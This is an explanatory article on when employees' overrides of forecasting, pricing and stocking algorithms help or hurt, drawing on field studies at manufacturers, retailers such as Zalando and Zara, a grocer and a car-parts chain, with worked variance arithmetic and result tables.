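# When people override algorithms well and badly: the evidence from logistics, retail and other operations

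## What an override is and how to tell whether it helped

Many companies use software to forecast demand, reorder stock, set prices, choose boxes for parcels and plan delivery routes. Most of them also let employees change the software's output. Researchers in operations management, the study of how firms make, store and move goods, call such a change an override. They have tried for decades to establish when overrides improve a firm's results and when they worsen them.

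Suppose a drinks wholesaler's software forecasts that one shop will sell 100 crates next week. A planner knows that the town is holding a festival, which is not in the software's data, and raises the forecast to 130. This is a forecast adjustment, an override of a demand forecast. (If she had left the forecast alone but ordered more crates than the software computed from it, she would have overridden the order instead.) The festival is local knowledge, a relevant fact that the person has and the algorithm does not. Economists call this private information. The planner's discretion is the wholesaler's permission to change the forecast, and her adherence is the share of forecasts she leaves unchanged.

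If the shop sells 125 crates, the planner's forecast was off by 5 and the software's by 25, so the override helped. If it sells 105, hers was off by 25 and the software's by 5, so the override made the forecast worse, even though the festival was real.

### Who has the last word

A planner's power over a decision depends on where the firm puts her in the process. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets the discount on each product every week, and that discount stands unless a manager intervenes (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). At Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, the software only recommended markdowns for clearance sales, and a manager in each country decided (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023, *Believing in Analytics*). *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and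 Steele, 2025) tested a third arrangement at a chain of car-parts shops, where merchants could change the demand forecast and an inventory algorithm then computed the stock from the changed forecast.

The effect of doing nothing therefore differs between firms. A Zalando manager who is busy or indifferent follows the algorithm by default, while a Zara manager has to settle on a price every time, so old habits can influence each decision. In the car-parts arrangement, merchants adjust only the demand forecast, where they might plausibly know more than the algorithm, and the computer handles the trade-off between empty shelves and idle stock. Because the computer calculates the order from the forecast, an override affects the order only indirectly. If the algorithm orders in full pallets, raising a forecast by 30 crates may change the order by a whole pallet or not at all. A better forecast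 does not necessarily earn more money, and Kesavan and colleagues found support for this in their data.

### Two opposite errors, and why the override rate reveals neither

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's output when following it would give better results. Automation bias is the opposite error. It means accepting an automated output, or failing to act because the system gave none, when other available evidence shows that this is wrong. Both errors have occurred in laboratory experiments, and the same workforce can make both. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of evidence from the public sector, reports that people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways but also tend to defer to them, giving more attention to the factors the algorithm emphasises.

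Both definitions depend on which choice would have been better, and a count of overrides doesn't include that information. Suppose 40 of 100 recommendations are wrong. An employee who overrides exactly those 40 makes no errors, yet her adherence is only 60%. A colleague who overrides five good recommendations and accepts the rest has 95% adherence but makes 45 errors, because he also accepts all 40 bad ones.

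Override rates from real companies are just as hard to interpret. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe a food manufacturer whose forecasters adjusted 91% of the software's forecasts and a retailer whose four forecasters adjusted about 8%. The retailer's staff had more than 26,000 forecasts to get through each week, and Fildes and Goodwin suspect that they lacked the time to adjust more, so the low rate is weak evidence that they trusted the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company whose experts, a year after the firm installed an inventory system, were overriding it more than 80% of the time. That rate could reflect aversion to the system or a sensible response to a poor one, and the figure alone cannot separate the two. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) makes the same point about individual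 decisions, where rejecting advice can reflect aversion or an adequate judgement of the relevant factors.

### Where good and bad overrides come from

The festival is an example of missing data, probably the most familiar source of a good override. Zalando's category managers each watch a narrow part of the fashion market, and much of what they learn about trends is hard to turn into data that a pricing algorithm can use. People can also know about a recent change before it shows up in the data. If a competitor across the road closed its shop on Monday, the sales history up to Sunday is out of date, and someone who saw the closed shop knows more than the software can infer until new sales arrive.

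An algorithm can have complete data but an incomplete objective, which is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise or minimise, such as profit, unused box volume or route length. For example, an ordering algorithm might minimise the cost of holding stock but leave out the hours that staff spend unloading it. A manager who moves an order to a quieter day is then correcting the objective rather than the forecast. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, lists users' belief that an algorithm ignores certain costs as a known reason for overriding it.

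Software also fails. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automatic pricing raised to $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01, with small vendors losing up to £100,000. Spotting these errors took no special expertise, but someone had to look and have the authority to correct them.

People often make bad overrides because they react to noise, the random movement in sales that nobody can predict. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random fluctuation. In one of these experiments, participants kept adjusting even when a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. A large forecast error last month can also prompt an adjustment this month,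 as Fildes and Goodwin noted in a later conference abstract, whether or not the error is informative.

Optimism pushes adjustments upward. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that planners who raised a forecast moved it the wrong way more often than planners who lowered one. At Zara, the main suspected cause of overrides was habit. Managers had long set prices by watching how quickly stock was running out, and they kept doing so after the firm introduced software that maximised revenue. Private incentives are harder to observe. A sales manager whose bonus suffers when shelves are empty has a reason to want a high forecast, whether or not it is accurate. Fildes and colleagues cite a study of a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

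A single override can have both good and bad sources. A Zalando category manager may be right that a style of boot is going out of fashion. But these managers always propose the same discount in every country, partly because they handle so many products and markets, whereas the algorithm prices country by country. The override then reflects what the manager knows about boots but also gets the discount wrong in, say, Finland. Whether it helps depends on which effect is larger.

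### The arithmetic of an adjustment

For forecasts this comparison has an exact form. Let $e$ be the algorithm's error, its forecast minus actual demand, and let $a$ be the person's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is $e + a$. It is smaller in size than $e$ only if

$$(e+a)^2 < e^2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a^2 < -2ea.$$

So $a$ must have the opposite sign to $e$ and be less than twice its size. In the festival week with sales of 125, the algorithm's error was −25, so any increase below 50 crates would have helped. With sales of 105, the planner again had the direction right, but the error was −5, so only an increase below 10 crates would have helped.

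Over many forecasts the question becomes whether errors shrink overall. Assume for the moment that neither the algorithm's errors nor the adjustments lean up or down on average. The variance of the final error, a measure of how widely it scatters, is then

$$\mathrm{var}(e+a) = \mathrm{var}(e) + \mathrm{var}(a) + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(e,a).$$

The second term is always positive. Every set of adjustments adds its own scatter. The third term, the covariance, is negative when the person tends to push against the algorithm's errors. The total falls below $\mathrm{var}(e)$ only if

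$$\mathrm{cov}(e,a) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{var}(a).$$

Kesavan and colleagues derive this condition in their web appendix, and the car-parts merchants they studied met it. They also restate it as a requirement that the correlation between error and adjustment be less than −0.5 times the ratio of the adjustment's standard deviation to the error's.

Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 20 crates and the planner's adjustments have one of 10. Her adjustments then reduce the variance of the forecast errors only if their correlation with the algorithm's errors is below −0.25. At exactly −0.25, the variance is 400 + 100 − 100 = 400, the same as without her adjustments. At −0.5 it falls to 300, a standard deviation of about 17 crates. At −0.1 it rises to 460, a standard deviation of about 21, so the planner makes the forecasts less accurate even though she tends to correct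 the algorithm in the right direction.

A planner's overrides can reduce accuracy even when she knows things the algorithm does not and uses that knowledge perfectly. Suppose that local events account for 64 of the 400 units of error variance, and that she removes that part completely. If she did nothing else, the variance would fall to 336. But while reviewing every product, she also adjusts forecasts on hunches unrelated to actual demand. If these adjustments have a standard deviation of 10, they add 100 to the variance, bringing it to 436, so her overrides make the forecasts less accurate overall. If their standard deviation were 5, they would add only 25, and the total would be 361, still below the original 400.

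Overconfidence about the size of adjustments does similar damage. If the correlation is −0.4, adjustments with a standard deviation of 10 lower the variance from 400 to 340. If the planner doubles every adjustment, the correlation doesn't change, but the variance rises to 480.

An override can also improve a forecast by correcting bias, which the example set aside. If the software always forecasts 10 crates too many, a planner can learn from past errors to subtract 10 from every forecast, without knowing about any festival. Kesavan and colleagues therefore warn that better accuracy after human review is not in itself evidence of private information. A firm could program a constant correction once and stop paying someone to make it. A planner's claim to have private information doesn't show that she has it, either. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets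 (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of information unavailable to the algorithm.

### What would have happened otherwise

All of these calculations require $e$, the error the algorithm would have made on its own. For many overrides, nobody can observe the equivalent. If a manager cuts the price of a coat from the algorithm's €80 to €60 and the shop sells 50, nobody can observe how many it would have sold at €80. That number is the counterfactual, the result that would have happened without the override or, for a case the manager left alone, with one.

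Comparing the coat with others that kept the algorithm's price does not show whether the discount helped, because the manager did not pick this coat at random. Perhaps she had heard that the style was fading. The coat would then have sold badly at any price, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the bad sales she foresaw to her discount. Private information like this can make an override better, but it also biases the comparison. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe it as an unobserved confounder, which is something that affects both the decision and the outcome and that the analyst cannot see.

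Stock decisions are hard to evaluate because sales figures do not show how much more customers would have bought if a shelf had not run empty. *ORPR* (2025) reports a 30-day field test of a stock-ordering model at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Its results leave out stockouts and the losses from them because the developers could not infer from observed sales what would have happened under different stock decisions.

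The person who makes the overrides faces the same gap. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a supervisor who finds out whether the machine was right only when she acts, as a doctor learns whether a suspected tumour is real only after ordering a biopsy. In some conditions, she keeps overruling the machine indefinitely without ever concluding whether it is better or worse than she is. In others, she wrongly comes to believe that the machine is the better judge. This is a theoretical result, so it does not show how common such supervisors are. It does mean that systematic overriding need not come from an aversion to algorithms, as ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, points out.

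### What different kinds of study can show

The weakest evidence is a before-and-after comparison. If a firm gives its planners discretion in March and profit is higher in April, the rise could be due to warmer weather or perhaps more advertising. Researchers can improve on this by comparing the change with the change over the same period in a group not subject to the new rule, a method called difference-in-differences. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used it to evaluate two changes to the screens of Zara's pricing software. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which may not be true.

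Forecast logs are much better for judging overrides of forecasts. The logs that Fildes and colleagues collected from four companies record the system's forecast, the final forecast after adjustment, and actual demand. Since raising a forecast does not by itself make customers buy more, the analyst can compare both forecasts with the same outcome, which nearly eliminates the counterfactual problem. The problem returns when a low forecast leads to a small order and the product sells out, because recorded sales then understate demand. Logs also cover only the adjustments planners chose to make, not those they would have made to the forecasts they skipped, and they measure accuracy rather than profit. They are weaker still for judging price overrides, because they show the outcome under only one of the two prices.

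When a firm or institution assigns similar cases to several people more or less at random, researchers can sometimes estimate the outcomes they cannot observe. The most developed example comes from courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who use a risk score to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. But defendants are assigned to judges largely by chance, and some judges release far more people than others. The researchers used these differences to estimate how defendants below any given risk score would have behaved if all of them had been released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse. By this measure, 90% of the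 judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better, a split that an average across judges would have hidden.

The strongest design is to let people make their overrides and then block some of them at random. Huelden and colleagues did this at Zalando, where managers proposed discounts as usual. The firm applied the proposed discounts to one randomly chosen set of products and kept the algorithm's price for another. In the first of two experiments, the managers making the proposals did not know about the test, so they could not change their behaviour in response. The researchers assigned whole clusters of similar products together, because a shopper who finds one boot at full price may buy the discounted boot beside it, which would distort a comparison between the two. Because the assignment was random, managers' private reasons for wanting a discount were equally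 common in both groups and did not confound the results.

Even so, each result applies only to the overrides that the experimenters blocked. The first experiment covered only the half of the managers' proposals that a forecast ranked as least promising, and blocking those raised profit. The second blocked all proposals and found no significant effect on profit. Someone who had read only the first might have advised Zalando to end managers' discretion. The tests lasted 15 and 13 days, so they measure only short-run effects.

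Instead of blocking individual overrides, experimenters can randomise how much discretion people have. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) examined merchants' power to override in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) assigned 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company to no overrides, unlimited overrides or a limited number. Researchers can use such a test to see how people choose their overrides when they know the rules, which they can't learn by blocking overrides secretly. They still have to decide what counts as success. The workers with unlimited overrides reduced both the stock in the machines and sales, and whether the company gained from that depends on how much a lost sale costs compared with an unsold snack.

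## Demand planners who adjust computer forecasts

Demand planners forecast how much of each product a company's customers will buy. In most companies, they start from statistical forecasts that software produces for every SKU (stock-keeping unit, a distinct product in the firm's stock system) each month, or each week in much of retail. The software usually extrapolates from the product's past sales. A common method is exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. The planners review these forecasts, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and raise or lower some of them. The company then uses the final forecasts to plan production or compute its orders.

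In their 2009 study, Fildes and colleagues followed this routine at four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. The three manufacturers forecast monthly and the retailer weekly. The researchers watched the review meetings, where staff discussed promotions, the weather, stock levels and news about customers. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* reports that the drug company held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

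To compare the software's forecast with the final one, the researchers used the absolute percentage error. For a forecast $F$ and actual sales $A$ it is

$$100 \times \frac{|F - A|}{A}.$$

In the festival week, when 125 crates were sold, the software's forecast of 100 had an error of 20% and the planner's forecast of 130 had an error of 4%. Companies usually average this percentage error over many products, and planners call the reduction from their adjustments "forecast value added". A few very large errors can dominate the average, so the researchers trimmed the most extreme values and also reported the median. Rash increases can also raise the average more than rash cuts, because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be 300% too high.

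### Results at the four companies

Fildes and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* gives the share of forecasts adjusted as 75%, but this is an average across companies and is close to the actual rate only at the manufacturers. The retailer supplied more than four-fifths of the data and adjusted about one forecast in ten, so the share adjusted in the pooled data was only 19%.

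A table in the 2006 working paper, an earlier version of the study, divides the adjusted forecasts by direction. An adjustment went the wrong way if the planner raised a forecast that was already too high or lowered one that was already too low.

| Adjustment | Number | Mean error, software → final | Median error, software → final | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
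| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

Across all the adjusted forecasts at the manufacturers, planners' changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Planners cut the mean error by 20.3 points when they lowered forecasts but increased it by 10.5 points when they raised them. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* estimates that if the manufacturers had banned increases, adjustments would have improved the mean error by more than 20 points, counting only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about 9 points, more than double what the planners achieved.

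When planners at the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell slightly but the mean error rose by a third, because a few of the increases made forecasts far less accurate. A manager who looked only at typical cases would conclude that the increases were worth making.

Fildes and colleagues found that the drug company's adjusted forecasts were the least biased and the retailer's the most. Planners at the other firms said they adjusted forecasts mainly because of promotions, but this was not so at the drug company. That may have spared its planners some guesswork about how well a promotion would do, though four companies are too few to be sure.

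### Why cuts did better than increases

The manufacturers' planners were fairly good at picking which forecasts to change. When they raised a forecast, the software's number had typically been about 10% too low, and the adjusted number was typically about 9% too high. They had noticed a real error but made a correction about twice as large as needed, which is roughly the point at which an adjustment stops improving accuracy. When they lowered a forecast, the software's number had typically been 14% too high, and the final forecast was only about 2% too low.

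Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to optimism. Planners often raise a forecast because of a promotion or a price cut, and the sales and marketing staff who tell them about it tend to be enthusiastic. Bad news is less likely to come with such enthusiasm. The researchers also considered whether planners were right about the promotion but wrong about the month. If so, one adjustment in the wrong direction should rarely have been followed by another. But 33% of the manufacturers' next adjustments were also in the wrong direction, and for increases the figure was 43%.

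Optimism may not explain the whole gap. Planners can't cut a forecast below zero but can raise it without limit, and forecasts that are far too high have an especially large effect on the mean percentage error. The software's mean error was also much larger for the forecasts that planners lowered, so cuts had more error to remove. Medians are less affected by both problems. The software's median errors were almost equal for the two groups, and by this measure cuts still removed 5.0 points of error, compared with 2.6 for increases. Cuts therefore did improve accuracy more than increases, but by a smaller margin than the means suggest.

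Other research does not always find optimism about promotions. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reviews earlier work, including a study of a manufacturer whose managers often adjusted promotional forecasts by too much, and laboratory work in which people forecast too little during promotions and too much in normal weeks.

### Why large changes did better than small ones

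Large adjustments were more likely than small ones to be in the right direction. Among increases at the manufacturers, 74% of those above the company's median size were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For cuts, split the same way, the figures were 79% and 63%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* argues that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. It says planners make small changes when the information is doubtful, or sometimes just to show that they have done their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings adjust more of the products that come up early, then tire and accept the forecasts for the rest.

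Fildes and colleagues tested whether forbidding small adjustments would improve forecasts by cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments in data they had held back. At the manufacturers, the mean error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones, while the medians changed little. The small downward adjustments had mostly been in the right direction, so cancelling them lost some accuracy, and cancelling the small upward ones left the large, far too optimistic ones in place. The 2009 paper reports that small adjustments often reduced accuracy, but the time they take is a stronger argument against them.

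In the same test, halving every adjustment helped more with increases, reducing the manufacturers' mean error on raised forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1%. But the software alone had an error of 32.3% on these products, so even the halved increases made the forecasts less accurate on average.

The planners had little chance to discover any of this themselves. Their screens didn't reliably compare their accuracy with the software's. Three of the four systems had a field for notes, but when the researchers asked about old adjustments, the planners couldn't explain them from their notes. They also treated each promotion as a new event, even when the company had run many like it.

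### Were the planners trying to be accurate?

A planner may raise a forecast by 10% even though she knows the extra sales are unlikely. She may want spare stock on the shelf, or her manager may have set a sales target and expect the forecast to match it. In either case she is not aiming for accuracy, so it seems unfair to count her forecast as a mistake.

This objection is largely correct for the retailer. Its planners often estimated a level that demand was unlikely to exceed, rather than the most likely demand, so that the shops would not run out. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. For the products whose forecasts they raised, the software's forecasts had shown no typical bias, but the adjusted forecasts were typically 39% too high. The retailer's results are therefore poor evidence about whether planners can predict demand.

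This was still a bad way to plan stock. The planners called their numbers forecasts, so colleagues could mistake them for expected sales. Ordering systems generally assume that a forecast is unbiased and add safety stock to it, so a company whose forecasts already include a buffer can pay for the same protection twice. The retailer also hadn't worked out how much risk of running out was worth accepting.

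The objection is weaker for the manufacturers. All the planners the researchers interviewed said accuracy was an objective, although the drug company preferred to forecast too much rather than too little. Their adjustments are better evidence than their statements. They lowered almost as many forecasts as they raised, and most of the forecasts they raised had been too low. Someone who only wanted spare stock would have had no reason to choose those products. In *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin list senior managers' targets among four main reasons for adjustments, alongside special events, a wish to feel ownership of the forecast, and mistaking noise for a real change. They also cite a survey in which accuracy was generally the most important aim.

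Fahimnia and colleagues tested more directly whether stock considerations affect forecasts. Their experiment had 368 participants, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. Each participant saw 30 weeks of sales and forecast the next week's, then repeated the task with three other sets of data. Some were also told the retailer's service level, the probability that it gets through an order cycle without running out of stock. The researchers told everyone, in writing and aloud, to forecast only the most likely sales because other departments would deal with stock. They paid each participant $5, plus up to $10 for accuracy.

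For a product with a long shelf life, participants who heard nothing about service levels came within about 1% of the benchmark, which was the average of past sales plus an allowance for promotions. Those who learned that the retailer wanted a 98.5% service level forecast too much, by 3.4% in ordinary weeks and 7.2% in promotional weeks. When the service level was 85%, which people in the industry regard as low, participants forecast slightly too little.

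So forecasters do mix stock requirements into their forecasts, but not necessarily on purpose. The participants did it despite clear instructions not to, and it left them somewhat worse off. The effect was small compared with the manufacturers' increases, which had a median of 20% and a mean of 58%, so a desire for spare stock seems unlikely to explain most of the manufacturers' excess. The experiment did differ from a planner's job, because participants made their forecasts from sales history and had no software forecast to adjust.

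### Six datasets together

Four companies are a small sample, and one of them was partly forecasting the wrong thing. Fildes and colleagues pooled about 147,000 forecasts in 2025 and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of SKUs. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, and downward ones typically helped, especially when they were large.

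Results vary widely around the average. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the work, give figures ranging from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate. So whether a company should let its planners adjust forecasts depends heavily on the company.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023), an article on the same six datasets in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, reports that about half of the adjusted forecasts became more accurate and less biased. For small adjustments, chance alone would produce this result. If the software's forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, moving each one by one crate in a random direction would improve about half of them. Large random changes would improve fewer than half, because many would go in the right direction but much too far. A planner who makes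 large changes and improves half of her forecasts therefore probably does know something useful. She may still reduce overall accuracy if her failures are bigger than her successes.

Information from sales and marketing, a large error in the previous forecast, and optimism all prompt planners to adjust forecasts, according to *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024). Only the first is likely to contain much local knowledge, and in the pooled data planners seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues instead. Accuracy improved when the researchers statistically corrected the adjusted forecasts for bias, so some of the planners' error was predictable enough for a company to correct while keeping the planners.

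### What changes when the software is better

The software at the four companies was not very good. Nobody had tuned it properly, and staff sometimes fitted it to only the last six months of sales. At the retailer it did worse than a naive forecast, which repeats the previous period's sales. Even at the manufacturers, the software's mean error was 60.5%, against 37.5% for the naive forecast, on products whose forecasts planners left alone. Some of the planners' success may have come from correcting forecasts that better software would have got right.

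*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners who worked with a machine-learning system at a large European grocer. The data contain 30 million forecasts from 2019, one for each product, shop and day. The system accounted for discounts, the weather and other factors that older software often left to people. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate.

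*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by Kühne Logistics University in Hamburg, where two of the researchers worked, reports that planners adjusted about 5% of the forecasts, which would be some 1.5 million. Half of the adjustments helped. Planners paid most attention to expensive, fresh or discounted products. One recurring mistake was to adjust for weather or a discount that the system had already included. Suppose the system raises a forecast from 100 packs to 140 because of a discount. A planner who then adds the usual 40 packs for a discount, as would have been right with the older software, enters 180 and counts the discount twice.

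Planners did better when they knew about something the system could not account for, such as a local event or a competitor's actions. According to Hoberg, this knowledge raised the chance of improving a forecast to more than 70%.

Cuts therefore work better than increases with both old and new software, and knowing about a specific event helps with both. Adjustments produced an average gain at the manufacturers but not at the grocer. Large cuts still seem to reflect good information, but large increases may not. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because a grocer that forecasts daily sales of fresh food differs from a drug manufacturer in many ways besides its software.

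*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment that varied human involvement within one company. A multinational maker of consumer goods used machine learning to forecast what a large Chinese online retailer would need. The process had six steps, from converting the retailer's data to releasing the final numbers. The researchers randomly divided 1,888 SKUs into three groups, capping the third to limit the workload. For 873 SKUs, nobody could intervene. For 746, forecasters could intervene in two main steps, in which the system estimated the retailer's share of demand and then weighed the company's forecast against the retailer's own. For the other 269, they took part in all six steps. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience and did not know the purpose of the study.

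The table gives the estimated forecast errors. For two-week forecasts, a value of 1.00 means the average error was as large as demand. "New" products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Product and forecast horizon | No intervention | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
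| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Full involvement halved the error for established products 13 weeks ahead but roughly doubled it for new products both two and 13 weeks ahead. Limited involvement was best for established products two weeks ahead, and its effects for new products were not statistically significant.

Full human involvement made forecasts for new products worse, even though these products have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from. Revilla and colleagues suggest that people are also poor at reading short, noisy histories and see patterns that aren't there, whereas with an established product they know what is normal and can recognise a real disruption. This is a conjecture, because the experiment measured errors and not reasoning. The researchers conclude that people help least when uncertainty is high and the horizon is short. But in their data,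 the product's age seems to have mattered more than the horizon, since full involvement was just as harmful for new products in forecasts 13 weeks ahead.

These numbers have several limitations. The algorithm ran for 50 weeks, but the researchers analysed only the last week, in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. About 27% of the SKUs were new, so the fully involved group probably contained only about 70 new products. The paper also defines its 13-week measure confusingly, partly as an error and partly as a ratio of forecast to demand, so it is unsafe to compare the two horizons directly. Because full involvement meant intervening in every step, including data handling, the results do not isolate the effect of adjusting a finished forecast.

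### Calling the forecast "AI"

A new forecasting system can also change how planners behave, even if it is no more or less accurate than the old one. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. In all three studies, people tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. They made larger corrections to poor forecasts from an AI system than to those from a traditional model, even when the two performed identically. The researchers think people expect more from AI and are therefore more disappointed by its errors.

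A larger correction can help by removing a persistent bias, but it does harm if the error was random. Either way, identical errors call for identical corrections, so at least one of the two responses must have been the wrong size.

The effect of the label seems to depend on what people compare AI with. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of results and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. Participants' beliefs responded most strongly to past success when they thought the forecaster was human. The experiment tested beliefs and gave participants no forecasts to adjust, so it does not contradict the finding about planners. It does suggest that people do not always react more strongly to what an AI system does.

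Planners at the retailer could at least tell when the forecasts were getting better. McKinley and colleagues found that the planners made smaller adjustments as the system improved, so some of the larger adjustments may have been made during the changeover.

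## Merchants at a car-parts retailer who overrule stocking decisions

A better forecast benefits a retailer only if it improves what the retailer stocks. Two randomised experiments in car-parts retailing therefore measured profit. On average, merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% in one experiment and raised profit by 4.92% in the other.

Merchants are head-office buyers who decide which parts the chain's shops carry. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* explains why these decisions are difficult. Each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and drivers who need a repair will go elsewhere rather than wait. Demand is so low that retailers in this industry sell through their stock only about once a year. Shops therefore risk paying to hold parts that don't sell and losing sales when they don't have the part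 a driver needs.

The researchers do not name the retailer, but both experiments probably took place at the same one. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked on both, joined by Dayton Steele on the later one. After the 2020 study, George Mason University, where Kushwaha is a professor, reported that he and Kesavan were working on further experiments with the same firm. This does not prove that the firm was the same, and even if it was, its software and staff may have changed between the experiments.

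### Keeping parts that the software would remove

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* is about removing parts from shops. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each shop using data such as local car registrations, the weather and the part's history. It flagged underperforming parts for removal. Merchants could reject a flag and keep the part, and they did so more than half the time.

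For 12 months the retailer ignored some of these rejections. For each part, it randomly selected about 15% of the shops and removed the part there, as the software recommended, whatever the merchant had decided. In the other 85%, the merchant's decision stood. This let the researchers compare the same part in both groups of shops. Their main analysis covered about 4,400 parts that the software had flagged in at least 30 shops.

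The researchers counted profit as the margin on sales less the cost of holding stock, which management put at 25% of what the part cost. Overrides still lowered profit when the researchers changed this figure to 20% or 30%. The result also held when they treated a removed part as earning nothing, which means that the parts merchants kept did not, on average, earn enough to cover their holding cost.

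Merchants' overrides lowered profitability on mature and declining parts but raised it on growth-stage parts, which are new to the market. According to George Mason University, the gain on growth-stage parts was more than 23%, but overrides lowered profitability overall because the vast majority of car parts are mature or declining.

New parts have little sales history at the retailer. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which buys the parts directly from the manufacturer. A company such as Bosch therefore sees which parts of a new model are selling long before the retailer does. Merchants said in interviews that they and their suppliers share such information all the time, but the software had no access to it.

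### Changing the forecast instead

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, which reports the later experiment, appeared online in 2025 and in a special issue of *Management Science* in January 2026. In this experiment, merchants could change the forecast used by the inventory algorithm, but not the stocking decision itself.

The experiment covered 17,476 different parts from 96 suppliers. Twenty-four merchants reviewed them, about 730 parts each. This time the researchers randomised parts rather than shops. The algorithm used its own forecast for some parts and the merchant's version for the rest. The process added the average part to about five shops and removed it from about 21.

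Kesavan and colleagues found that profit was 4.92% higher with the merchants' changes than with the algorithm alone. The gain remained when the researchers trimmed extreme profits, ignored leftover stock or excluded parts with no sales, although excluding those parts removed nine-tenths of the observations. The estimate varied a good deal between these checks, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

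To see where the gain came from, the researchers used a common framework in which people do a task well if they have motivation, opportunity and ability. They took a part's gross margin (units sold in the previous year times the margin on each) as a sign of motivation, its age as a sign of opportunity and the size of its supplier as a sign of ability. Overrides raised profit more for parts in the top half by gross margin, for new parts and for parts from the 17 largest suppliers, which provided about half the range. Age made by far the biggest difference to the gain per part.

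Splitting the product range in half by margin hides how few parts mattered, so the table splits it into tenths, using figures from the web appendix. It gives the effect of overrides in standard deviations of profit, and a positive number means the merchants helped.

| Parts ranked by gross margin | Effect of overrides on profit | Share of total gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | +0.495 | 61.7% |
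| Second | +0.233 | 21.0% |
| Third | +0.071 | 8.5% |
| Fourth to sixth | none detectable | 6.2% |
| Seventh | −0.041 | 1.5% |
| Eighth | −0.026 | 0.7% |
| Ninth | −0.006 (weak evidence) | 0.4% |
| Bottom tenth | none detectable | 0.2% |

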